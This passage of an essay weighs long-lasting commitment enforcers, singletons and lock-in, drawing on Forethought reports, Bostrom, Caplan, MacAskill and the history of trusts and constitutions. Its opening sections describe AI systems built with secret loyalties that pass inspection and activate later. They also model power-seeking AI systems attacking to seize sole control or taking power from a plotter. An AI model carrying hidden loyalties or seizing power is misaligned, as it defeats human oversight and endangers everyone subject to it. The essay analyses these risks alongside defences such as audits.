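Whoever builds the enforcer could also corrupt all these safeguards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) explains why advanced AI would make seizing power easier. A coup has always needed cooperation from many people, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could seize power without anyone else's cooperation, even in an established democracy.

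The report describes three routes. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that passes inspection and takes effect later. Or a few officials could get sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to increase their power until nobody could stop them.

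An enforcer meant to last for centuries is unusually exposed to all three. It needs a force that obeys it over everyone else, and a small team would probably build the enforcer and have access to it first. Once it was running, the spare copies and regular resets that *AGI and Lock-in* recommends would preserve a secret loyalty along with everything else.

Permanence also makes the enforcer more tempting to capture. Suppose a plotter has a one in ten chance of success and would make the attempt only for an expected gain of more than three years in power. If he would control the enforcer for five years, his expected gain is half a year, so he leaves it alone. If his family would control it for 300 years and he values all those years equally, his expected gain is 30 years, so he makes the attempt.

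Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies set rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. For a joint enforcer, this would mean that no single country or company builds all of it and every party can test it before it has any power. These precautions would probably protect the parties better than any rule in the enforcer's charter, because people can still enforce them at that stage.

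A successful plotter might not stay in charge for long. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has made it much easier for the AI to take power.

Even enforcers with good purposes carry this risk. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that would-be totalitarians could capture bodies set up to monitor dangerous technologies worldwide. It says a permanent totalitarian regime isn't particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. Those are good reasons not to worry much about most monitoring bodies, but they are much weaker for a singleton, because its builders would already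 have solved the technical problems and there would be no outside world to resist it.

### What rival states do for each other

Bostrom lists several ways the presence of other states can limit the damage when one state adopts a ruinous policy. The failing state may fall behind its competitors, or they may invade it or intervene. Its citizens can leave, or they can look at more successful countries and demand reform. Science and technology from abroad eventually reach it. All of these processes would stop in a bad singleton.

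Suppose each state in a divided world has a 0.1% chance per year of falling under a terrible regime, and its neighbours' influence gives each terrible regime a 2% chance per year of ending. In the long run, about 5% of states will have terrible regimes at any time. A singleton with the same 0.1% risk would have a 26% chance of going bad within 300 years and a 63% chance within 1,000, and with no neighbours to influence it, it would never recover. If its annual risk were a hundred times lower, its chance of having gone bad would stay below the divided world's 5% for about 4,900 years. A singleton meant to last millions of years therefore needs either an extraordinarily low risk of going bad or some way to recover.

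Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. People could then still compare these societies and move between them. This could correct most local failures, such as a bad economic policy in one region, but not a failure of the singleton itself, which could close the borders or abolish the variety.

Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements makes a similar case for keeping at least two powers. A single autocrat could impose his narrow values on everybody and leave them nowhere else to go. Two systems would allow comparison and healthy competition, and people with different moral views could trade with each other. Anyone unsure which values are right has reason to want more than one set of values to survive.

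Bostrom also says that some singletons would add an expensive layer of bureaucracy, and that a group trying to create one by force could start a war with powers strong enough to fight back.

### Caplan on a world state that doesn't end

Bryan Caplan discusses the Soviet collapse in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He uses "totalitarianism" to mean governments such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which tried to remake human behaviour and controlled almost every part of life to do it. These governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan asks whether they ended because such regimes can't last or because the world was lucky.

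He thinks it was mostly luck. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. To last, a totalitarian government therefore has to make sure that each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before.

According to Caplan, rival countries make it very difficult for a totalitarian regime to last. Contact with freer countries disillusions its future leaders, but if it cuts itself off, it stops learning from others and falls so far behind that its rivals can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. It could let science and the economy stagnate, which might even make it safer, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule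 against dangerous change.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would help such a regime much, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid after Stalin. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could find secret sceptics within the ruling party, and about medical treatments that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

He then estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000.

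| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork. If a totalitarian world government requires a single country, his numbers imply about a 20% chance of the world uniting. The contrast between the last two rows is the most useful because it shows how heavily his estimate depends on political unification. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

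Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. He thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest, because others would learn of it and catch up. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2008, because if AI can speed up AI research, a country with a small lead may pull ahead faster than its rivals can catch up.

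Caplan's historical examples are governments with enormous ambitions, so they are weaker evidence about an enforcer that protects one treaty and otherwise leaves people alone. Such an enforcer wouldn't need terror or an official ideology. But if its ambitions grew, it would have the same freedom from outside pressure that makes Caplan's world government dangerous.

### The dangers of a world without a singleton

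A world with several top-level powers can still have arms races, and one of those powers may win. Bostrom observes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky. People who reject an agreed enforcer may end up living under one that somebody else imposes.

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how this could happen between two AI systems that seek power. The first attacks as soon as it can. The second starts later and prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds, leaving one supreme power, if

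attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. If it is 25 days behind, its defence isn't ready until day 35 and it loses. The systems' own development time cancels out because both need it. In another of the philosophers' examples, the lag is probably months and an attack takes days, which makes the chance of a single winner at least 92%. The example shows that a modest head start could be decisive when attacks are quick, but it isn't a forecast, and the model leaves out bargaining.

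Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think that several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single superintelligence would be safe one time in ten, but about a tenth of a large group would be on humanity's side, and people could form coalitions with them. Their argument assumes that whether one system shares humanity's values is independent of whether the others do. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, the whole group could be hostile. They also acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between the machines.

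How these risks compare depends heavily on how likely a seizure of power is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody will seize supremacy if nobody agrees on an enforcer, and a 60% chance that such a ruler will be terrible. If nobody seizes it, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic war. The total risk of disaster is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25,

the same as Caplan's figure for a united world. If the chance of a seizure is only 10%, the total falls to 15% and a divided world looks better. The disasters aren't equally bad, though. People who survive a war can rebuild, while the subjects of a permanent tyranny can't, and Caplan wonders whether endless totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

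The best argument for acting early is Bostrom's point that a singleton created before one side wins could share benefits more fairly than the winner would. However, two powers could get much of this fairness by agreeing to divide resources, without putting a single authority over both.

### Getting the same benefits with less power

Bostrom worries that evolution through competition could lead to a world nobody wants, and this problem also has several possible remedies. Assadi calls such an outcome an evolutionary future and gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and usually won fights over land. Nobody chose the outcome, but over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than the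 people they displaced.

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and strong defences a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of getting none of the three is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least 21%. A singleton is only one possible remedy, but it's hard to be very confident that even one of the three will appear.

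A singleton could also have limited duties, such as preventing nuclear war and protecting a short list of treaties. This would reduce the harm it did while it was working properly and leave people free to decide almost everything else. But an enforcer that can impose one rule on every government is strong enough to impose others. The limit exists only in its goals, so the landowner would again be relying on the people who built it.

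An enforcer is much safer if its abilities are limited as well as its duties. Neither treaty-bound military machines nor a joint force weaker than either great power could rule the world. In the landowner's case, a charity that holds the felling rights and can only say no is safer for a similar reason, since it can block a sale but can't run the district. The drawback is that somebody stronger may eventually ignore the refusal.

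Strong coordination among states would leave every party able to resist, which avoids the dilemma's third step but brings back the second. Assadi suggests that future technology may make such coordination easier even among people with different values, and that their values may also converge. But every important state would have to keep agreeing for 300 years, and the states that break away may be the fastest-growing.

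Strong defences would let a society keep a costly promise without conquering or persuading its rivals. If a country could hold off any attacker cheaply, it could set aside half its land for three centuries and grow more slowly than its neighbours without fear of invasion. Its people could still look abroad for better ideas, and they might be able to leave. But the same defences would protect a tyrant from foreign intervention, and they would not stop the country's own voters from opening the land to loggers.

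## When a commitment outlives its reasons, and how it can be revised

Suppose that in 2190 the landowner's forest is still standing and its guardians have kept every term of the commitment. The climate has become much drier, and hydrologists find that the trees are taking water that a town downstream needs. The landowner protected the forest partly for the sake of that town, which it used to shield from floods. Nobody has captured the enforcer and its goals haven't drifted, but the guardians are now harming the town by keeping the commitment.

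### Three definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future call this kind of danger lock-in, but define it differently. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe, the loss of humanity's long-term potential, as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Humanity could die out, or civilisation could collapse for good or survive in a terrible form. Ord considers key aspects of the future locked in when they become "almost impossible to change".

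In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors reject this definition because it depends on who must be unable to make the change. The forest's guardians have the keys and the machines, so they could let the loggers in tomorrow, but they never will because their makers built them not to want to. It's hard to say whether that makes the change impossible. The paper therefore defines lock-in by how predictable the outcome is. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if people were notably uncertain about it before, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

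MacAskill also thinks that "cannot change" leaves out some of the most important cases, in which rulers could change society but won't. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the distant future to be. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after building superintelligence. Even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically, its victory could still make the future predictably better or worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses both "persistent path-dependence" and "lock-in", and keeps "lock-in" for arrangements that become "effectively permanent".

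An enforcer that reliably keeps an important promise creates lock-in, as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it. Suppose the forest has a 40% chance of surviving until 2326 without an enforcer and a 99% chance with one. The enforcer removes almost all the uncertainty about the forest's survival, as the landowner wanted. One forest is not important enough to count as lock-in, but the same enforcer could uphold a treaty that divides up the stars, which would be.

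The definition doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that it applies equally to a rash decision and to the settled view of a society that has thought hard and is still open to changing its mind. Ord's wording handles this better, because under it a society that can still reconsider doesn't count as stuck. Anyone judging an enforcer needs to know both how likely its terms are to last and whether somebody could change them for a good reason.

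### How much this century may settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures spread in squared units, so a fall of a third narrows the spread by only about 18%. A forecast of the future's value that would typically be off by 10 units today would be off by about 8 in 2100.

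He offers the figure as his own judgement and doesn't derive it. It also depends heavily on AGI arriving, and he cites the forecasting site Metaculus for a 90% chance of that by 2100. Even if he is right, this century would settle a great deal but leave most of the variance.

One of his reasons is lock-in escape velocity, in which a government uses a short hold on power to gain a longer one. Commitments can deepen in the same way. The whole world might at first agree only to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to stricter ones. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent institution, and without anyone planning it.

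According to a footnote in Forethought's collected edition of the essay, an institution can last indefinitely only if its hazard rate more than halves each time its age doubles. If a government's terms keep doubling in length and it has a 90% chance of surviving each one, its hazard rate only halves each term, so it is certain to fall eventually. If its chance of failing also halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has an 81% chance of never falling.

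### Whether to wait

If so much could soon become permanent, it seems sensible to put off lasting decisions. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, explains that MacAskill doesn't want people to impose their judgements on later generations, who may disagree and will probably know more. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass and thinks people should keep it fluid. His ideal is a "long reflection", lasting perhaps many centuries, in which a civilisation safe from disaster works out what a flourishing society would be before it locks in any values or spreads to the stars.

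*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly recommends ending the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions, so that nobody has to make them in a hurry. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists practical ways to keep options open, such as delaying decisions about how to govern space, slowing the intelligence explosion and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

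Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements accepts much of this. People who sign too early might give away resources they later realise they could have used well. Most societies stop children from taking on debt or getting tattoos for the same reason. Mistakes could also be harder to repair after an intelligence explosion, because people might no longer be able to work to earn back what they had lost. But those who wait until they are wiser miss the bargains that are possible only while the outcome is uncertain.

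The paper also argues that early deals may be fairer. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing how to arrange society without knowing which position in it they would occupy. He showed that if they all maximise their expected welfare, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted total welfare. Two powers that don't know which of them will end up stronger are in a slightly similar position. Once they find out, the terms of any deal will mostly reflect their relative strength. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper concedes, because real governments already know a good deal about their prospects.

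The two views are more compatible than they seem. People who want to spend centuries deciding how to use the stars can still agree now that no single power will own them all, which would leave more parties with a say later. Sharing power early is therefore much easier to defend than fixing how anyone must use it, and Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only ownership.

### The lock-in paradox

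An agreement to wait also needs an enforcer, because if every country but one agreed to leave the stars alone for a century, that country could take them all. MacAskill argues that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages of his book in which he proposes protecting certain forms of free speech and encouraging political experiments. He also suggests international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Otherwise, he argues, whichever ideologies produce the greatest military powers would suppress all the rest.

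If lock-in will happen either way, MacAskill would favour open-minded and exploratory values over narrow ones. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes this passage and criticises him for paying too little attention to conscience. An enforcer would face this problem because keeping every moral question open might require it to restrain people whose faith forbids them to treat some as open.

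Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to hold the world to a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself fix values through its dominance, which is the danger it is supposed to prevent. He allows that competition might make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulators would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people want regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose an open contest. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

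He seems right that an enforcer able to stop every country from claiming stars could also take them for itself. But his argument is weaker against protections that need little central force, such as a treaty between several powers that can each resist the others.

The dispute also depends on how likely one competitor is to win outright if nobody intervenes, which Hanson thinks is improbable. A regulator with a 20% chance of permanently imposing its own values is worth having only if it lowers the chance of somebody else doing so by more than 20 percentage points. It can't do that if the chance is only 10% to begin with, so someone who accepts that estimate should side with Hanson.

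*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise in which an institution is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The rest of this section covers how to write such exceptions.

### What a way out is worth

Suppose a deal has a 70% chance of being wise, which would leave the parties 10 units better off, and a 30% chance of being a mistake, which would leave them 20 units worse off. If they wait, they will find out which it is, but starting late reduces the gain from a wise deal by 2 units.

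They could also sign now and include a voiding clause, which lets a named judge cancel the deal later if it was ill-conceived when they made it. This judge cancels 80% of bad deals, but also 10% of good ones.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bind now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Wait, and the deal is still on offer | 0.7 × (10 − 2) | 5.6 |
| Wait, and the deal has gone | | 0 |
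| Bind now with a voiding clause | 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 | 5.1 |

Waiting is better than an irrevocable deal if the chance that the offer will last is above 18%, but it is better than a deal with the voiding clause only if that chance is above 91%. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on the deal being irrevocable.

The value of such a clause depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge cancels a fraction *b* of bad deals and *g* of good ones, the deal is worth 1 + 6*b* − 7*g*. A judge who tossed a coin would cancel half of each and reduce the deal's value to 0.5, compared with 1 if there were no clause. A judge who cancelled 80% of the bad deals would still do more harm than good if they also cancelled more than 69% of the good ones.

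The table's figures also hold only if cancelling a bad deal undoes all the damage. If half the loss has happened before the judge rules, the deal with the clause is worth only 2.7. A voiding clause is therefore much more useful in a deal that divides money held in escrow than in one that allows a forest to be cut down.

### Jefferson, Madison and the nineteen-year law

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without using it up. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time, and that no public debt should last longer. He thought the power to repeal old laws wasn't enough, because factions and self-interested representatives would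 get in the way.

Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age and might leave the country with no government between constitutions. Property would lose value whenever the laws protecting it were about to end. He also argued that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly help repay them. He thought people tacitly consent to a law if they could repeal it and don't.

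Under Jefferson's rule, the protection of the forest would lapse in 2045 unless renewed, and it would need 15 renewals to last until 2326. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the protection would have only a 46% chance of lasting that long. Under Madison's rule, the protection would continue until a majority repealed it. An expiry date therefore lets a group that can block legislation end a law it could otherwise only preserve.

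Madison's objections seem decisive against putting an expiry date on everything at once. His argument from tacit consent is weaker, because people's silence is little evidence of consent when repeal is very difficult, and no evidence under a singleton that ignores their votes. Even without Jefferson's rule, half of the written constitutions adopted since 1789 were gone within about 19 years, which is close to his schedule.

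### Expiry dates and temporary constitutions

Short commitments can also lead to longer ones. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* imagines that the country leading in AI pauses development for a month. At the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and then several more. They could also invite every country to a convention with a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. Governments that would never accept a pause of several decades might accept one month, and they would decide on each extension with the latest information and better AI advice.

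In 1993, as apartheid was ending, South Africa's negotiating parties agreed on an interim constitution that set out 34 principles for its replacement. An elected assembly then wrote the permanent text. The Constitutional Court sent the first version back in September 1996 because it didn't meet all the principles, and approved a revised one in December. The principles gave the white minority guarantees before it gave up power, and the majority didn't have to accept a final constitution written by unelected negotiators.

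Temporary arrangements can also become permanent by default. The founders of West Germany meant their 1949 Basic Law to serve only until the country reunited. When it did, in 1990, the eastern states joined under that law, which is still in force. Most Germans have been content with it, but inertia could preserve a bad provisional constitution just as easily.

An expiry date on an office protects people only if somebody can make the office-holder leave. Ancient Rome appointed dictators in emergencies and limited them to six months in office. For centuries they gave up their powers, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who by then commanded armies that nobody else in Rome could match, became dictator for life. Forethought hopes that gradual extension will prolong reflection, but rulers also use it to prolong emergency powers.

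Expiry dates also weaken credibility more than most other devices do because, as with fixed-term deals between great powers, both sides may prepare for the end instead of cooperating. The forum version of *How to Make the Future Better* nevertheless suggests temporary limits on claiming resources in space. Expiry dates seem to suit this case, because the unclaimed resources will be roughly unchanged when the limits lapse.

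### Entry tests and caps

Some safeguards apply before anyone signs. Forethought warns against rash deals, using the example of Russia in the early 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Hyperinflation was destroying savings and few people understood shares, so many quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

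The vouchers were only partly to blame. In 1995 and 1996 the government also transferred stakes in some of the country's largest oil and metal companies to a few bankers through auctions widely seen as rigged. Still, the voucher episode shows how quickly an equal distribution can become unequal when people are poor and don't know what they are selling.

Forethought suggests that people who want to make early deals could be required to pass a test showing that they understand the stakes. If anything, this would make the deals more credible, because someone who has passed can't easily claim later to have been confused. But it would give power to whoever writes the test and to people who can afford good advice. Societies already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia. A test would also have done little for a Russian family that understood its voucher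 but needed food that week.

A cap would have helped that family more. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to pledge more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The limit would have to cover all of a person's deals combined. Otherwise, someone could lose 10% of what she had left in each of ten deals and keep only about 35% of her original claim.

How much of a trade's benefit a cap removes depends on why people want to trade. In the great-power example, the gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is worth only 100 to each side. If the winner had to give the loser a tenth of its winnings, the gamble would be worth about 3,000 to each, compared with 5,000 for an equal split. Most of the benefit remains under the cap because even a small share protects a cautious party from ruin.

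Ava, who wanted more resources in case a certain moral theory turned out to be right, would lose much more from a cap. If Ben could sell her only 5 of his 50 units, the expected good from her resources would rise from 545 to about 594 instead of 1,040. A cap therefore works much better for people seeking insurance than for people who want to stake everything on their convictions.

Caps don't weaken the promises people are allowed to make, and they limit the harm from mistakes nobody notices. But they can't correct a bad deal once people have made it. They also leave existing inequalities largely in place, which favours whoever starts with the most.

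### Voiding clauses

Courts already cancel some contracts, for example if one party signed under duress, if both were mistaken about a basic fact, or if the terms are outrageously one-sided. Poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought suggests letting judges cancel early deals on much broader grounds, partly because people may become wiser very quickly during an intelligence explosion. The parties could also name a future AI model as the judge.

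The people who most need such a clause are the least likely to ask for one, since someone reckless enough to pledge all her future income probably won't insist on a way out. Forethought therefore suggests that the law could require the clause in some or all deals, especially those over future income.

The harder problem is telling mistakes from bad luck. Someone who insures her house against lightning and never makes a claim has lost her premiums, but buying the policy was still sensible. In a wager over future resources, one side always loses, and the loser has an incentive to describe the loss as a mistake that the judge should undo. If the other side expects this to work, it will demand better terms or refuse to sign.

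The clause also gives great power to the judge and whoever chose it. If an AI model could void a treaty between the United States and China, the company that trained the model might be able to decide who owned half the world's future resources. Both governments would want to examine the model before signing and keep a sealed copy, so that nobody could alter it later. A panel of models from rival developers would also make it harder for one company to decide the result.

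A voiding clause wouldn't help the town downstream. Nobody in 2026 could have known how dry the climate would be in 2190, so the promise was reasonable when the landowner made it. The town needs a judge who can respond to changed circumstances as well as original mistakes.

### The nearest purpose to the founder's

The law of charitable trusts has a rule for revising commitments called *cy-près*, from the old French for "as near as possible". If a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the money to the nearest purpose the founder would have accepted. The managers of waqfs (Islamic endowments) mostly lacked this option.

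Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The United States abolished slavery before his heirs' claim to the money was decided. In 1867 a Massachusetts court ruled that the trustees could use the funds to help recently freed people, a use Jackson would almost certainly have approved of.

Courts have been much stricter about changing a purpose that is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million to help people in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. After her death, the shares' value rose to hundreds of millions. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court kept it in Marin because spending it there was still possible, even if it might have been inefficient.

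Following a founder's wishes closely can also protect the worst part of them. Augustus Bacon, a United States senator, left land to the city of Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people only. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the park could not exclude Black visitors. Georgia's courts then decided that segregation had been essential to Bacon's purpose, so they refused to open the park to everyone and gave the land to his heirs. The Supreme Court upheld their decision in 1970.

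Under the traditional rule, the town would probably lose, because it is possible to keep the trees standing. English law has been more flexible since 1960. A court can now change a charity's purposes if, given the spirit of the gift, they no longer provide a "suitable and effective" way of using the property. Because the landowner wanted to protect the town, a court might allow the trustees to thin the forest.

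*Cy-près* weakens a commitment's credibility less than a voiding clause does, mainly because the property stays in charitable use. The people who ask for a change usually can't keep the money, so they have less reason to invent an excuse. The exception is a founder's heirs, who may profit if the court refuses to adapt the trust, as Bacon's heirs did. The rule gives most power to judges, who must guess what a dead person would have wanted. That was easy in Jackson's case, six years after he died, but the guess could become little more than the judge's own opinion if the founder had been dead for three centuries.

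### Amendment rules and unamendable clauses

An amendment rule lets living people change a commitment if enough of them agree, instead of asking what the founder would have wanted. Changing the American constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. This veto makes the constitution's promises very believable, but it also lets a small minority block changes that everyone else wants.

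A commitment may last longer if it is easier to change. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions with more flexible amendment procedures tended to last longer. People who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. Similarly, people who can remove an enforcer may be more likely to keep it if it can revise outdated rules.

Some constitutions make a few clauses unamendable. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or abolishes democracy, partly because Hitler had so easily used the previous constitution to dismantle it. This is a national example of the lock-in paradox, since the founders fixed a few principles to prevent anyone from using a vote to end future elections.

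Founders can protect terrible principles just as firmly. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any future amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Several states ratified it, but the Civil War interrupted ratification, and in 1865 the country instead adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Many who voted for the earlier amendment were trying to keep the country together, so they probably thought it was a wise compromise.

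Human courts can set a commitment aside even when its text doesn't allow it. The constitution of Honduras declared its ban on re-electing presidents unamendable, but the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president took a second term after a disputed election in 2017. An automated enforcer that strictly followed the text would have upheld the ban, but a similar enforcer of the slavery amendment of 1861 would also have prevented abolition.

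An unamendable clause therefore becomes far more dangerous as enforcement improves. A founder with a perfectly reliable enforcer should make far fewer terms unamendable than one who must rely on judges. She might include only the amendment procedure and perhaps a ban on a few irreversible acts, such as using weapons that could end civilisation.

The landowner could forbid felling for profit and let a court approve other cutting if the forest were seriously harming people nearby. To stop her heirs from inventing a drought, she could require that any money from the timber go to the town. She could also require two thirds of the adults living in the district to agree, which would give the decision to people who had to live with the result. The promise would be weaker than the one she first had in mind, because a logging company in 2200 might persuade or bribe enough of them. But the town could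 get its water back without overthrowing the enforcer.
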